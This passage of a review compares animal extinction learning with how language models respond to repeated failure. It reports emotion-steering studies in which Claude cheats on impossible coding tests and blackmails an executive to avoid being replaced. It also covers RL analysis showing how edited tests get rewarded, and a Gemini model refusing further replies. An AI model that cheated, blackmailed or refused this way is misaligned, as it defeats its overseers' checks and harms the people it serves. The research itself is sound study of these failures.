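Harris and colleagues then trained rats with a signal A, which sometimes appeared alone and sometimes together with a second signal, X. When A alone always brought food and the combination brought it only sometimes, the rats persisted longer with the combination. When A alone brought food only sometimes and the combination always did, the rats persisted equally with both. If only the chance of food after each signal mattered, the rats should have persisted longer with the less reliable signal in both arrangements. The results make sense if the rats learned about failure in the presence of particular signals, so that what they learned about A still applied when X was added, but what they learned about the combination did not apply to A alone.

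Experimenters can also equalise the rate of reward by changing how long a signal lasts. A 10-second signal that brings food a third of the time provides the same amount of food per minute of signal as a 30-second signal that always brings it. *The partial reinforcement extinction effect* reports four experiments that used this method, and the less reliable signal still produced more persistent responding.

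Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025), in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, matched the rate of reward in much the same way in mice, but found no difference in extinction between signals that had always brought food and signals that had brought it half the time. The mice had still learned how reliable each signal was, because when a signal ended without food, they searched the food tray more if that signal had always been followed by food. The rat experiments are strong evidence that failures can affect persistence apart from the rate of reward, but the mouse experiments are a reason not to assume that they always do.

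Explanations based on similarity also have a problem. If animals persist because extinction feels like more of the partial schedule, then a partial schedule should also feel like extinction, and earlier experience of going unrewarded should affect how readily they learn on one. *Mechanisms of the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, a University of Sydney thesis, found that such experience made no difference to the speed of learning on either a partial or a continuous schedule.

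### When the effect is small, absent or reversed

Even when partial reward makes a behaviour last longer, it may make the behaviour less common overall. In *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, Hochman and Erev (2013) had 24 students choose repeatedly between two buttons. One always gave 8 points. For the first hundred trials, the other gave some students 9 points every time and gave others either 17 or 1 unpredictably, with an average of 9. After that, the second button gave everyone 1 point per press.

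After the drop, students used to unpredictable payments chose the second button 6% of the time, compared with 3% for the others. But before the drop, when it was the better choice, they had chosen it only 68% of the time, compared with 92% for the others. The gain in persistence was much smaller than the loss during training. In a second experiment, however, when the alternative was worth only 2 points, students with unpredictable payments chose the promoted button more often over the whole experiment, 58% of the time compared with 51%.

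Hochman and Erev's explanation resembles Capaldi's. They suggest that people choose whatever paid best the last few times they saw a similar run of outcomes. A student with unpredictable payments has seen a high payment follow several low ones, so another run of low payments is not a clear reason to switch. A student with steady payments has never seen a low payment from that button, so they have no such memory as a reason to keep choosing it.

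The effect does not always appear. Cazares (2025), in *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory*, taught mice that a tone could signal an electric shock, then played the tone without shocks and measured how much they froze. For some mice every tone had come with a shock, and for others only half had. The two groups lost their fear at about the same speed. Cazares changed the length of the tone, the number of training trials and the strength of the shock, and in one experiment paired only 10% of tones with a shock, but still found that partial reinforcement had no effect on extinction.

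Earlier fear experiments with rodents had given mixed results, while experiments with people had consistently found the effect. The human results are hard to reconcile with Amsel's frustration theory as a general explanation, because those experiments withhold a shock, and people are unlikely to be frustrated by its absence. At least in those cases, something other than frustration must make the response last.

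In some experiments, behaviour that was rewarded more often lasted longer. John Nevin's theory of behavioural momentum compares a well-rewarded behaviour to a heavy moving object, which is harder to slow down. Frequent reward should therefore make behaviour more persistent, but stopping the reward is also a bigger and more noticeable change for an animal that always received it. Which schedule produces more persistence depends on which influence is stronger. Seitz and colleagues describe an experiment in which Nevin put pigeons through many cycles of training and extinction. There was a small partial reinforcement extinction effect in the first few days, but after 75 days or more the results fitted momentum theory instead. Because the theory allows either outcome, it is hard to refute unless it also specifies, before the experiment, how strong each influence will be.

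Reversals are especially common when the same animal or person experiences both schedules. Two similar experiments of this kind gave opposite results, and Lowe and colleagues built their model to explain why.

In Kruse and Overmier's experiment, rats heard one of two sounds and then chose between two levers. After one sound, pressing the left lever always brought food. After the other, pressing the right lever brought food half the time. When the food stopped, the rats kept choosing the right lever after its sound for longer than they kept choosing the left lever after its sound, which is the usual effect of rewarding a behaviour only sometimes.

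In Svartdal's experiment, people saw a sequence of two button presses on a screen and had to enter the opposite sequence. The computer confirmed 80% of correct answers when one colour was on the screen and 40% when another was. When the confirmations stopped, people kept answering correctly for longer with the 80% colour, which reversed the effect of less frequent reward making behaviour last longer.

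Lowe and colleagues argue that the important difference is the number of correct responses. Their model learns to predict the omission of a reward as well as its arrival, and it can link either prediction to a response. In the rat experiment, it links the prediction that food may not come to the right lever, because that is the correct lever for the unreliable sound. When all food stops, the model learns to predict no food after either sound, so it starts choosing the right lever after both, even though the left lever is correct for one of them. The left-lever response seems to disappear quickly partly because the model has switched levers, which Lowe and colleagues call "a sort of counterfeit extinction".

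In Svartdal's task, the same rule was correct for both colours, so expecting no confirmation could not prompt a switch to a different rule. The response that had been confirmed more often was stronger and lasted longer. An actor–critic model without the links from expectations to responses reproduced Svartdal's result but not Kruse and Overmier's.

Lowe and colleagues' model can explain why behaviour rewarded only sometimes lasts longer without assuming any change in how hard the animal tries. Expecting a reward to be omitted affects which response the animal chooses, and "frustration" could simply be a name for that expectation. But the model produced the effect only with settings that made it learn to expect omissions faster than it changed the links between expectations and responses. The model also shows that when another response is available, measuring correct choices can exaggerate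 how quickly a behaviour disappears.

### Extinction does not erase what the animal learned

An animal that has stopped responding has not necessarily lost the original learning, because an extinguished response can return without any new training. The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats extinction as unlearning. *The computational nature of memory modification* (2017) describes this assumption as widely recognised to be wrong for this reason.

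Sometimes an extinguished behaviour returns simply because time has passed. This is called *spontaneous recovery*. Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at the sound of a metronome that signalled food, then stopped when the food no longer came. After a break of minutes to hours, the metronome made them salivate again. Recovery tends to be stronger after a longer break and weaker after each new round of extinction, although Anselme and Güntürkün cite work in which rats still showed it after more than a hundred rounds.

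A change of surroundings can also bring a response back, which psychologists call *renewal*. A pigeon might learn to peck a key in a box with tan walls, then stop pecking when the walls turn green and the food stops. When the walls turn tan again, it resumes pecking. Renewal can also happen in a third place, where the animal has experienced neither training nor extinction. This suggests that leaving the place where extinction occurred is enough to bring the response back, and that animals connect extinction with its surroundings more closely than they connect the original learning with its own.

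In *reinstatement*, the reward itself brings the response back. Rats that had learned to work for cocaine injections and then stopped when the injections ended started again after a single injection. All three kinds of relapse would be hard to explain if extinction had removed the original learning. They also mean that if a behaviour is absent at the end of extinction, that is weak evidence that it has gone for good.

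Researchers agree less about what extinction does instead. Pavlov thought it added an inhibition that was less stable than the original learning. On a more recent view, time is part of the animal's surroundings, so waiting changes them just as moving to another box does. Gallistel, like Anselme and Güntürkün, thinks spontaneous recovery is a sensible way of checking whether food has returned.

Another possibility is that the animal treats training and extinction as two different situations and keeps a memory of each. Intermittent reward would make the two harder to tell apart. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* predicts that intermittent reward should make extinction slower but reduce later relapse, because unrewarded trials would change the original memory instead of creating a separate one. Cazares's mice offer little support for this, since their fear generally returned after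 a month on either schedule. But they had not shown the partial reinforcement extinction effect, so they are a poor test of a theory about its cause.

*Delaying extinction weakens the partial reinforcement extinction effect* (2022) reports that rats trained with partial reward showed less of their usual extra persistence when extinction began after a delay. The proposed explanation is that memories of going unrewarded become harder to retrieve over time, so the rats were less able to draw on the experience that would have kept them responding. The same forgetting would also explain why an old response can return some time after extinction. The result fits Capaldi's emphasis on memory better than it fits a theory based only on the rate of reward, because the delay did not change how often the rats had been rewarded during training.

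Artificial neural networks can relapse too. Anselme and Güntürkün describe a deep neural network that simulated an animal learning a behaviour, losing it through extinction and then returning to its original surroundings. The network used experience replay, meaning it kept training on stored records of earlier trials. Its old behaviour returned when the surroundings changed back, although nobody had programmed this or marked the change as important. Without experience replay, the behaviour did not return.

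## The case that failure creates a frustration-like state in language models

Amsel attributed the rats' extra speed in the double runway to frustration. A comparable explanation for language models is that a model tracks how its task is going, that this tracking includes something like a negative emotion when the task goes badly, and that this emotion-like component changes what the model does next. Most of the evidence comes from studies of withholding in context, in which researchers let a model fail within a single task, then read or alter its activations.

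### Finding a direction for desperation

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to recognise desperation inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 without relying on what Claude said about itself. They had Claude write stories for each emotion, on topics such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice, but did not let it use the emotion word or its direct synonyms. Claude had to convey desperation through what a character did, said and noticed, so that the resulting direction in the model's activations would not simply mark the word "desperate".

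They then ran the stories back through Claude and recorded its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar{a}_e$ is the average activation for the stories about emotion $e$, the direction for that emotion is

$$v_e = \bar{a}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\bar{a}_k,$$

which captures how desperate stories differ from emotional stories in general. As a last step, they recorded activations on unemotional dialogues, found the main ways in which those varied, and removed these from $v_e$. This kept differences in topic or phrasing from passing for emotion. Most of their readings come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

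To check whether the emotion directions responded only to gloomy vocabulary, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message from a user who felt great after taking Tylenol and wanted more, and varied only the dose. The "terrified" reading in the later layers was higher at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, although the user sounded just as cheerful. The 171 directions differed mainly along a line from fear and sadness to joy, and positions on this line correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. They treat this pattern as a sanity check, since much simpler language software would probably show it too.

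### Adding and subtracting desperation

In the speed test that Claude could not pass honestly, the "desperate" reading stayed low while Claude looked over the task and tried its first solution. It rose after the first failed test and kept rising with later failures, most sharply as Claude considered exploiting the pattern in the test lists. It fell once the tests passed. The reading also rose during a long coding session when Claude noticed that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. Nobody had rejected anything in that session, so the direction seems to respond to pressure on a goal as well as to bad news.

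These readings show that desperation accompanies failure. To test whether it also affects behaviour, Anthropic steered Claude on seven coding tasks whose tests could not be passed honestly. Claude cheated about 5% of the time with desperation subtracted at the strongest setting and about 70% of the time with it added at the same strength. Because the 5% is not Claude's unsteered rate, the difference overstates the effect of adding desperation alone. The speed test allows a comparison with unsteered runs. Claude cheated in 30% of those, in every run with a moderate amount of desperation added, and in none with the same amount subtracted. Steering towards calm reduced cheating across the seven tasks, from about 65% with calm subtracted at the strongest setting to 10% with it added at the same strength.

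In another test, Claude played an email assistant that learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge of replacing it was having an affair. Without steering, Claude blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Steering it moderately towards desperation raised the rate to 72%, and steering it away from desperation with equal strength lowered the rate to zero. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of the model because the released version recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone.

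Adding desperation often didn't visibly change Claude's writing. In one run, Claude reasoned calmly and methodically towards a program that would silently give wrong answers on other lists. Subtracting calm also increased cheating, but it made the text agitated, with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Someone judging frustration only by the model's words would have missed it when desperation was added.

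Only some unpleasant emotions increased blackmail. Adding sadness reduced it, as did adding happiness. A little anger increased it, but a lot led Claude to expose the affair to the whole company and so lose its leverage. Claude also blackmailed more when the researchers subtracted nervousness, apparently because it had fewer moral reservations. It is therefore too vague to say that models cheat because failure puts them in a bad state. The explanation needs a specific state, and desperation is the best candidate so far.

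Steering can also push activations further than any ordinary failure would. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) survey this research in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* and conclude that the states models reach on their own are weaker and less consistent than those steering produces.

Anthropic also did not find a lasting mood. The emotion directions mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a more durable state by training a probe on dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or talked about something else. The probe did well on similar dialogues, but in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. Claude may instead recreate desperation at each step from the failures in its input. If so, the state could last as long as those failures remain in the input, unlike a rat's burst of energy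 after an empty goal box, which fades within seconds.

### Gemma's distress under rejection

Google's open-weight Gemma models produce text that expresses distress. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks and rejected every answer, right or wrong. Some tasks were number puzzles with no solution, while others were as easy as naming the capital of France. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 10 for openly expressed negative emotion, and a score of 5 or more counted as high frustration.

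In conversations with seven flat rejections such as "Still incorrect", the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 reached high frustration more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average frustration score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. The forum version of *Gemma Needs Help* quotes a Gemma answer that includes the plan to "abandon all pretense of strategy and simply try random combinations". If Gemma did then try random combinations, that would resemble the behaviour of animals, which becomes more varied when a reward stops.

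When the user replied "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejecting the answers, Gemma's frustration stayed at about 1.7 from turn to turn, even on unsolvable puzzles, so being stuck was not enough to cause the increase. Soligo and colleagues also ran a test that kept the rejections but hid Gemma's earlier answers from it. By the fifth turn, about 14% of answers showed high frustration, compared with about 80% when Gemma could read its earlier answers. Much of the growth therefore comes from a loop in which Gemma reads its distressed answers and continues in the same tone, which can't happen in rats because they have no transcript of their earlier reactions to reread.

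This experiment cannot show that Gemma reacted to a disappointed expectation, even though a rejection resembles a withheld reward. Showing that would require comparing these conversations with ones in which the user first approved several answers. Without that comparison, the experiment cannot rule out that Gemma simply responds to criticism the way apologetic people do in its training text.

We also don't know whether distress makes Gemma worse at its work. Soligo and colleagues did not measure whether accuracy fell as frustration rose, and accuracy cannot fall on a puzzle that has no solution. Jhaveri and colleagues cite the study as evidence of worse performance, which goes beyond what it found. We have only scattered examples of an effect on behaviour. Some of Gemma's most extreme answers collapsed into repeated symbols, and Google's Gemini Flash once said it would no longer respond to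 messages of "Wrong" or "Incorrect".

Soligo and colleagues removed most of Gemma's distress with very little training. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer in a pair more likely relative to the worse one. They paired 280 frustrated answers to number puzzles with calm answers to the same puzzles. A single pass through these pairs cut high-frustration answers from 35% to 0.3%, averaged across all the tests, and frustration fell on ordinary questions as well as puzzles. Gemma's scores on mathematics, science and reasoning benchmarks did not fall. Training on calm answers alone did not help.

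This training might have removed the state or only stopped Gemma from expressing it. Soligo and colleagues found some evidence that it removed the state. Retraining only the later layers, which are closest to the output, did little, but retraining a handful of middle layers worked almost as well as retraining every layer. Internal signs of negative emotion also weakened, even when the retrained model processed the original model's frustrated answers. But the retrained model had not learned to recover from frustration. When the researchers started it partway through an extreme outburst, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated, about the same share as for the pretrained model.

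Google's next version, Gemma 4, no longer seems to show this frustration. In *Failing to ragebait the new Gemma*, Dhoot and Shah describe several failed attempts to provoke it.

### When developers can train the evidence away

If training on 280 examples can almost erase a model's frustration, then a measurement of frustration may reflect the developer's choices more than it reflects the model. Xiao and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to measures of AI welfare in general, since developers can produce or suppress the measured signs through training. A low frustration score might mean that nothing is wrong, or that the developer trained the model to sound calm.

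The reply is that a functional state needs only to predict behaviour. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs*, a forum post, defines functional welfare roughly as whatever a model tends to do that reflects its internal estimate of its own success or failure. On that definition, it doesn't matter that a developer's choices produced the state. Similarly, a medicine can cause or relieve anxiety, but a patient's level of anxiety still helps predict what they will do.

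Jhaveri and colleagues propose three tests for a frustration-like state. Different measures of the state should agree, and it should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it. If further training has changed the state, the retrained and original models should still differ when given the same conversation history. The shared history matters because a calmer Gemma writes calmer text, which then helps to keep it calm. Prediction in new settings is the best answer to Xiao and colleagues. Training could easily make a model's self-reports and tone agree, but a general tendency to break rules after rejection would be harder to disguise. Jhaveri and colleagues report such a tendency in Gemma.

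A state could pass all these tests and still not be much like an emotion. Williams (2026) argues in *Do bots feel bad?* that the directions researchers have found might be judgements, preferences or role-play. A chess player, for example, can know that a game is going badly without feeling bad about it. Claude also represents the emotions of users and fictional characters with the same directions it uses for its own replies, so an active "desperate" direction might mean that Claude is portraying a desperate assistant.

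Anthropic largely accepts the comparison with a character but argues that the directions still matter, because Claude does its work by playing the assistant. This seems right for explaining behaviour. If portraying desperation makes a model cheat, the portrayal is a frustration-like state for this purpose, whether or not the model feels anything.

Williams's other criticism is harder to answer. An unpleasant state should make a model try to end it, but researchers have hardly tested whether this happens. The closest attempt he discusses is by Ren and colleagues (2026), who gave models a command for ending a conversation. Models used it more in the kinds of conversation that they tended to rate as making them less happy, but this relationship was much stronger in some models than in others. It may also have arisen without any unpleasant state, because a model that has learned to treat a topic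 as inappropriate might both leave the conversation and report disliking it.

### Reward training or human text?

Amsel's rats found the empty box frustrating because earlier runs had taught them to expect food. A language model might learn its reaction to failure in a similar way, from being rewarded repeatedly in training. It might also have learned the reaction in pretraining, from many descriptions of people who fail and become desperate. If the reaction depends on reward, models that have only been pretrained should lack it.

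Pretrained models show some frustration even before post-training. Soligo and colleagues gave pretrained and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo the opening of an answer and had them continue it. On ordinary questions, when the opening stopped just short of an emotional outburst, the pretrained models expressed high frustration in 5% to 14% of continuations. Post-training widened the differences between the families. Given a neutral opening to a number puzzle, pretrained Gemma expressed high frustration 2% of the time and post-trained Gemma 6%, while post-trained Qwen and OLMo never did. Soligo and colleagues did not have the details of Gemma's post-training, so they could not tell whether reward or some other part of it caused the increase.

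Anthropic found something similar in Claude. Emotion readings from before and after post-training correlated at 0.67 on emotionally challenging prompts and 0.83 on neutral ones. Post-training adjusted emotion representations that Claude already had, making "gloomy" and "brooding" more active and "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" less active.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained several models to navigate a maze. At each step, a model read its position and the emoji on each neighbouring tile, then chose a compass direction. One emoji earned a reward, another a penalty, and the rest a very small penalty. The researchers chose emojis with no obvious good or bad associations, which makes it easier to see what reward training adds. They called the rewarded emoji Gold and the penalised one Mold, but the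 models never saw these names.

After training, Han and colleagues computed a Mold direction by subtracting the average activation on other routes from the average on routes that ended on Mold. They computed a Gold direction the same way. The two directions were nearly opposite, so they formed a single axis. Adding the Mold direction while a model worked on maths problems made the model repeatedly doubt and correct itself. In other tests, the same direction made models less confident and more likely to refuse requests, and it made their writing gloomier.

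Steering had the same effects in models that had never trained on the maze, so reward training had linked two arbitrary symbols to an existing axis rather than creating a new one. Han and colleagues call this a functional welfare axis and interpret it as the model's estimate of how far it is succeeding or failing at its goals. According to *How's it going*, a forum post about the study, the axis also tracks whether a model's answers to maths and general-knowledge questions are correct, even among answers given with similar confidence.

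This is the closest parallel so far to the learning in Amsel's theory, since reward training made a neutral symbol evoke a bad state. But Mold brought a penalty, and an animal can dislike a penalty without having expected anything better. A test of frustrative nonreward would have trained the models to expect Gold and then withheld it.

The evidence that the axis is emotional is also modest. Its overlap with the line from unpleasant to pleasant emotions was only 0.12, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, although Gold and Mold fell on the expected sides. Williams points out that on the maths problems, Han and colleagues read the axis just after telling the model whether it was right or wrong. Some of the tracking there may simply reflect what the model had just been told.

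Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) describe a similar axis in terms of value. In a passage that Williams quotes, they define value as the likelihood that models' "ongoing strategy will achieve their goals". This resembles Xu and colleagues' value neurons more than it resembles an emotion, and it could provide the expectation that a failure then violates. The task-badness direction that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues built is similarly factual, since the words it promotes describe the state of the work more than feelings. Both reward training and predicting stories in which people's plans succeed or fail would favour an accurate estimate of success, so finding such an estimate in a model doesn't show where it came from.

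Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), as summarised by Jhaveri and colleagues, found a "pain direction" in 25 models that is active when harm is aimed at the model, including when its work is repeatedly rejected. The direction was about as distinct in pretrained models as in post-trained ones, and in models with 2 billion parameters as in models with 72 billion. A pretrained model has not been rewarded for its answers, so the direction must come from text. Steering along it raised the rate of harmful choices from 0–4% to 25–75%, while equally strong steering towards fear did not have this effect. Without steering, the model never chose the harmful option, even in conversations that increased activation along the pain direction.

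A model can also have such a direction without its choices depending on it. Jhaveri and colleagues also report that Berg and Kaiser (2026) made models' activations more positive or negative without changing the text, and found that later choices shifted in proportion to the size of the change. In the OLMo family, the positive and negative directions hardly changed between pretraining and post-training. But in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, they had almost no influence on choices after pretraining. The influence emerged during direct preference optimisation, the method that Soligo and colleagues used to calm Gemma. That method compares pairs of answers and gives the model no reward that it could come to expect, so a link between a negative state and a choice can develop without any learned expectation of reward.

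Text therefore looks like the main source of the state, while later training affects what triggers it and how much it matters. This makes the state in models less like a rat's frustration than the shared name suggests. Rats that had earned four pellets held the bar down longer after a cut to one, so their reaction depended on what they had been getting. None of these experiments on models varied how much reward a model had been getting before it failed, and a model that has learned from text how desperate people behave would not need a history of reward to behave the same way.

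### Training on tasks that models mostly fail

Reward training could still make an inherited state worse. The forum post *We need to RL less* takes up an argument by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. Models learn most from tasks at the edge of their ability, which they will probably fail on any one try but pass at least once in 64 tries. If repeated failure activates desperation, desperation is probably active through much of a model's reward training, even during attempts that eventually succeed. Training would then produce a lot of reward hacking, which desperation makes more likely.

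The post recommends easier tasks, which a model passes about a quarter of the time, and better detection of cheating. Some readers doubted that developers would accept the loss of capability. One gave a hypothetical example in which each easier task teaches a tenth as much as a hard one but does a hundredth of the harm. A developer could then use ten times as many tasks and reach the same capability with a tenth of the misbehaviour. Nobody in the discussion knew whether the real numbers are close to these.

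Anthropic has some direct evidence for the argument's first step, that obstacles during training activate negative states at least some of the time. It ran some of its emotion probes over transcripts from Claude's reward training and examined the strongest readings. Most came from role-play that the task required or from emotional material in the prompt. But the "frustrated" probe also activated when a computer interface did not respond as expected, and the "panicked" probe activated when the interface was stuck or the data was contradictory. These examples do not show how often this happens or whether it makes the finished model more prone to desperation.

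Hard tasks could also teach a model to cheat even if desperation plays no role. When a model cannot solve a problem honestly, cheating may be the only way it earns a reward, and training will reinforce the cheating whatever state the model was in.

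## The case that reward training explains the behaviour without frustration

Reward training could explain how models respond to failure, as well as why they cheat on hard tasks. If a coding model earned more reward in training by trying again after an error than by stopping, it should learn to try again. If changing its approach earned even more reward, it should learn to do that. On this view, a model responds to failure in whatever way was rewarded in training, and a frustration-like state adds nothing to the explanation.

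A clear advantage of this view is that people wrote the rule that changes a model's weights, whereas nobody knows exactly how a rat's brain learns from an empty food tray. We can therefore calculate what the rule does when reward stops, and in its basic form it leaves the weights unchanged.

### How a reward changes the weights

Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $R(y)$ be the reward for that answer. The model's average reward on the prompt is

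$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y).$$

Training moves the weights in the direction that raises this average fastest, which is its gradient, written $\nabla J$. The rewards don't depend on the weights, so only the probabilities change. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which gives

$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

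The average on the right is over answers the model produces. There are too many possible answers for a program to list, but it can sample a few and average over those. With rewards of 1 and 0, each update makes the successful answers in the sample more likely.

Updates from a small sample are noisy. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, set out the standard remedy, which is to subtract a baseline $b$ that does not depend on the sampled answer:

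$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[(R(y) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

The difference $R(y) - b$ is the advantage. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

### Why removing all reward does not extinguish a behaviour

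Suppose that every answer earns the same reward, $c$. The expected update is then $(c - b)$ times the average that we have just seen is zero, so it is also zero, whether $c$ is 1, 0 or a heavy penalty. If all answers stop earning reward, the policy gradient therefore leaves each behaviour as likely as before, on average, whereas the Rescorla–Wagner rule lowers the value of a response on each unrewarded trial.

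A model with only two options shows what does remove a behaviour. Suppose that it cheats with probability $p$ and otherwise works honestly, and that a single weight $\theta$ sets the log-odds of cheating. The gradient is then

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{cheat}} - r_{\text{honest}}).$$

Only the difference between the reward for cheating and the reward for honest work affects how often the model cheats. Cheating declines when honest work earns more reward, not just because cheating is no longer rewarded. If an experimenter ended all reward and found a trained habit intact a thousand updates later, that wouldn't be evidence of frustration or of a learned tolerance for it, because the habit should persist by default.

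### A baseline that is out of date

The updates average to zero, but individual updates can still change the model. How they change it depends on the baseline, where the training algorithm can store something like an expectation from earlier training.

Xu and Ding's method keeps a running estimate $\hat{v}$ of how often the model succeeds on each prompt, and uses it as the baseline. After each answer the estimate changes by

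$$\hat{v} \leftarrow \hat{v} + \eta\,(r - \hat{v}),$$

which has the same form as the Rescorla–Wagner rule. In a later version, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SPO++*, reduce the weight of old results by an eighth at each update. Take a prompt that has always earned a reward and comes up at every update. When the reward stops, the estimate falls from 1 to 0.88, then 0.77, and it takes six failures to drop below a half. Meanwhile the failed answers have advantages of −1, −0.88, −0.77 and so on, so training pushes down whatever the model has just done.

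Most updates can slightly weaken a habit of cheating even when the average update is zero. Suppose that a model cheats 90% of the time, nothing earns a reward any more, and the baseline is still 1. The log-odds of cheating fall by 0.1 (times the step size) whenever the model cheats, and rise by 0.9 whenever it works honestly and fails. Because the model cheats nine times as often, these changes cancel out on average. If honest work then begins to earn a reward of 1, its advantage becomes 1 − 1 = 0. Honest attempts no longer offset the decreases from cheating, so the habit declines.

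*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the baseline can affect which option a program settles on. The program chose repeatedly among three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, using either a low baseline or a high one that made the updates equally noisy. With the low baseline, most choices counted as better than expected, so the program quickly settled on an option it had already been choosing, which was sometimes the one worth 0.7. With the high baseline, the program kept moving away from its recent choices, and all 15 runs ended on the best option, though more slowly. A follow-up, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), attributed the benefit of a common type of baseline to less aggressive updates.

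An outdated baseline could therefore produce something like the variability animals show in extinction. When reward drops, the old baseline is too high, so training discourages the habitual response and makes others more likely. Chung and colleagues set their baselines by hand and did not withdraw a reward, so the link to extinction is an inference. The effect also depends on details of the algorithm. Xu and Ding subtract the average advantage across a batch of prompts. If reward stopped on every prompt and every baseline stood at 1, every advantage would be −1, and subtracting the average would make them all 0. With their method, the baseline's lag matters only if reward stops on some prompts and continues on others.

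More variety is not always useful either. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) warns that too many negative advantages can make a language model's answers erratic. The method sets the baseline to 0 on prompts that the model mostly fails, so only the rare successes affect training.

### Learning only from failed answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, ran what amounts to an experiment on a baseline that never comes down. They trained models on mathematics problems but used only the wrong answers, each with a reward of −1. Correct answers had no effect. Rewards of 1 and 0 with a baseline stuck at 1 would give the same advantages. (Psychologists use "negative reinforcement" for something else, namely strengthening a response by taking away something unpleasant.)

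The main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 problems at a time. Zhu and colleagues then measured how many test problems the model solved in one try and how many it solved at least once in 256 tries. The second figure is high only if the model's answers vary in useful ways.

| Training | Solved in one try (%) | Solved at least once in 256 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
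| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| GRPO, using both | 76.3 | 95.5 |

Training only on wrong answers improved accuracy almost as much as GRPO, without making the model's answers less diverse. Training only on correct answers narrowed the model's range so much that, given many tries, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model. On a harder set of competition problems, the share solved within 256 tries rose from 46.7% to 53.3% after training on wrong answers, but fell to 43.3% after training on correct ones.

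When training lowers the probability of a token in a wrong answer, the other tokens gain probability, and the most likely ones gain most, so the model moves to its own second choices instead of behaving at random. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in its quick-answer mode, although its step-by-step reasoning mode was stronger. Training on wrong answers alone raised its score in the quick mode to 94.0%, close to its 94.5% in the reasoning mode, whereas training on correct answers alone didn't improve it. GRPO had the same effect, so training doesn't have to use wrong answers alone. This weakens the comparison with resurgence, even though an ability from earlier training appeared once the current behaviour lost ground.

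These models could already solve many of the problems, so their second choices were often good. On a task with no honest solution, the second choice might be a cheat. Training on failures could then make cheating more likely before any cheat had earned a reward.

### One success among eight answers

GRPO takes its baseline from the current answers, so it has no memory of past rewards. It also usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With rewards of 1 and 0, if $k$ of $G$ answers succeed, the formulas simplify to

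$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

For a group of eight answers, this gives:

| Successes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

(Some software uses a slightly different standard deviation, which gives 2.47 instead of 2.65.)

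If all eight answers in a group fail, the model learns nothing from them. *Beyond Variance* (2026) points out that this remains true even if each failure carries a penalty, because the penalty lowers the group's average by the same amount. Such groups are common. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries will fail all eight about 92% of the time. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that at the worst point of one training run, 85% of groups gave no signal. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of problems on which every attempt failed correlated at −0.86 with the model's relative performance. Part of that correlation is expected, since weaker models fail more often.

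If no honest program can pass a coding task and the model edits the tests in 1% of its attempts, all eight answers fail in most groups, and reward produces no update. In about 8% of groups at least one answer cheats, and it is usually the only one that passes. That answer gets an advantage of 2.65, and the seven honest attempts get −0.38 each. If four honest answers had also passed, the cheating answer's advantage would have been only 0.77. On an impossible task, every update that reward produces therefore favours cheating.

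Reward training can also reinforce shortcuts on hard mathematics problems. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training models on one problem at a time. Training on easy and medium problems mostly preserved or improved performance on other problems, but hard ones had very uneven effects, and some left the model worse than before training. In one harmful case, the model had earned its reward by writing only "40" in answer to a geometry problem. The answer was correct but had no reasoning behind it, and training made similar answers more likely.

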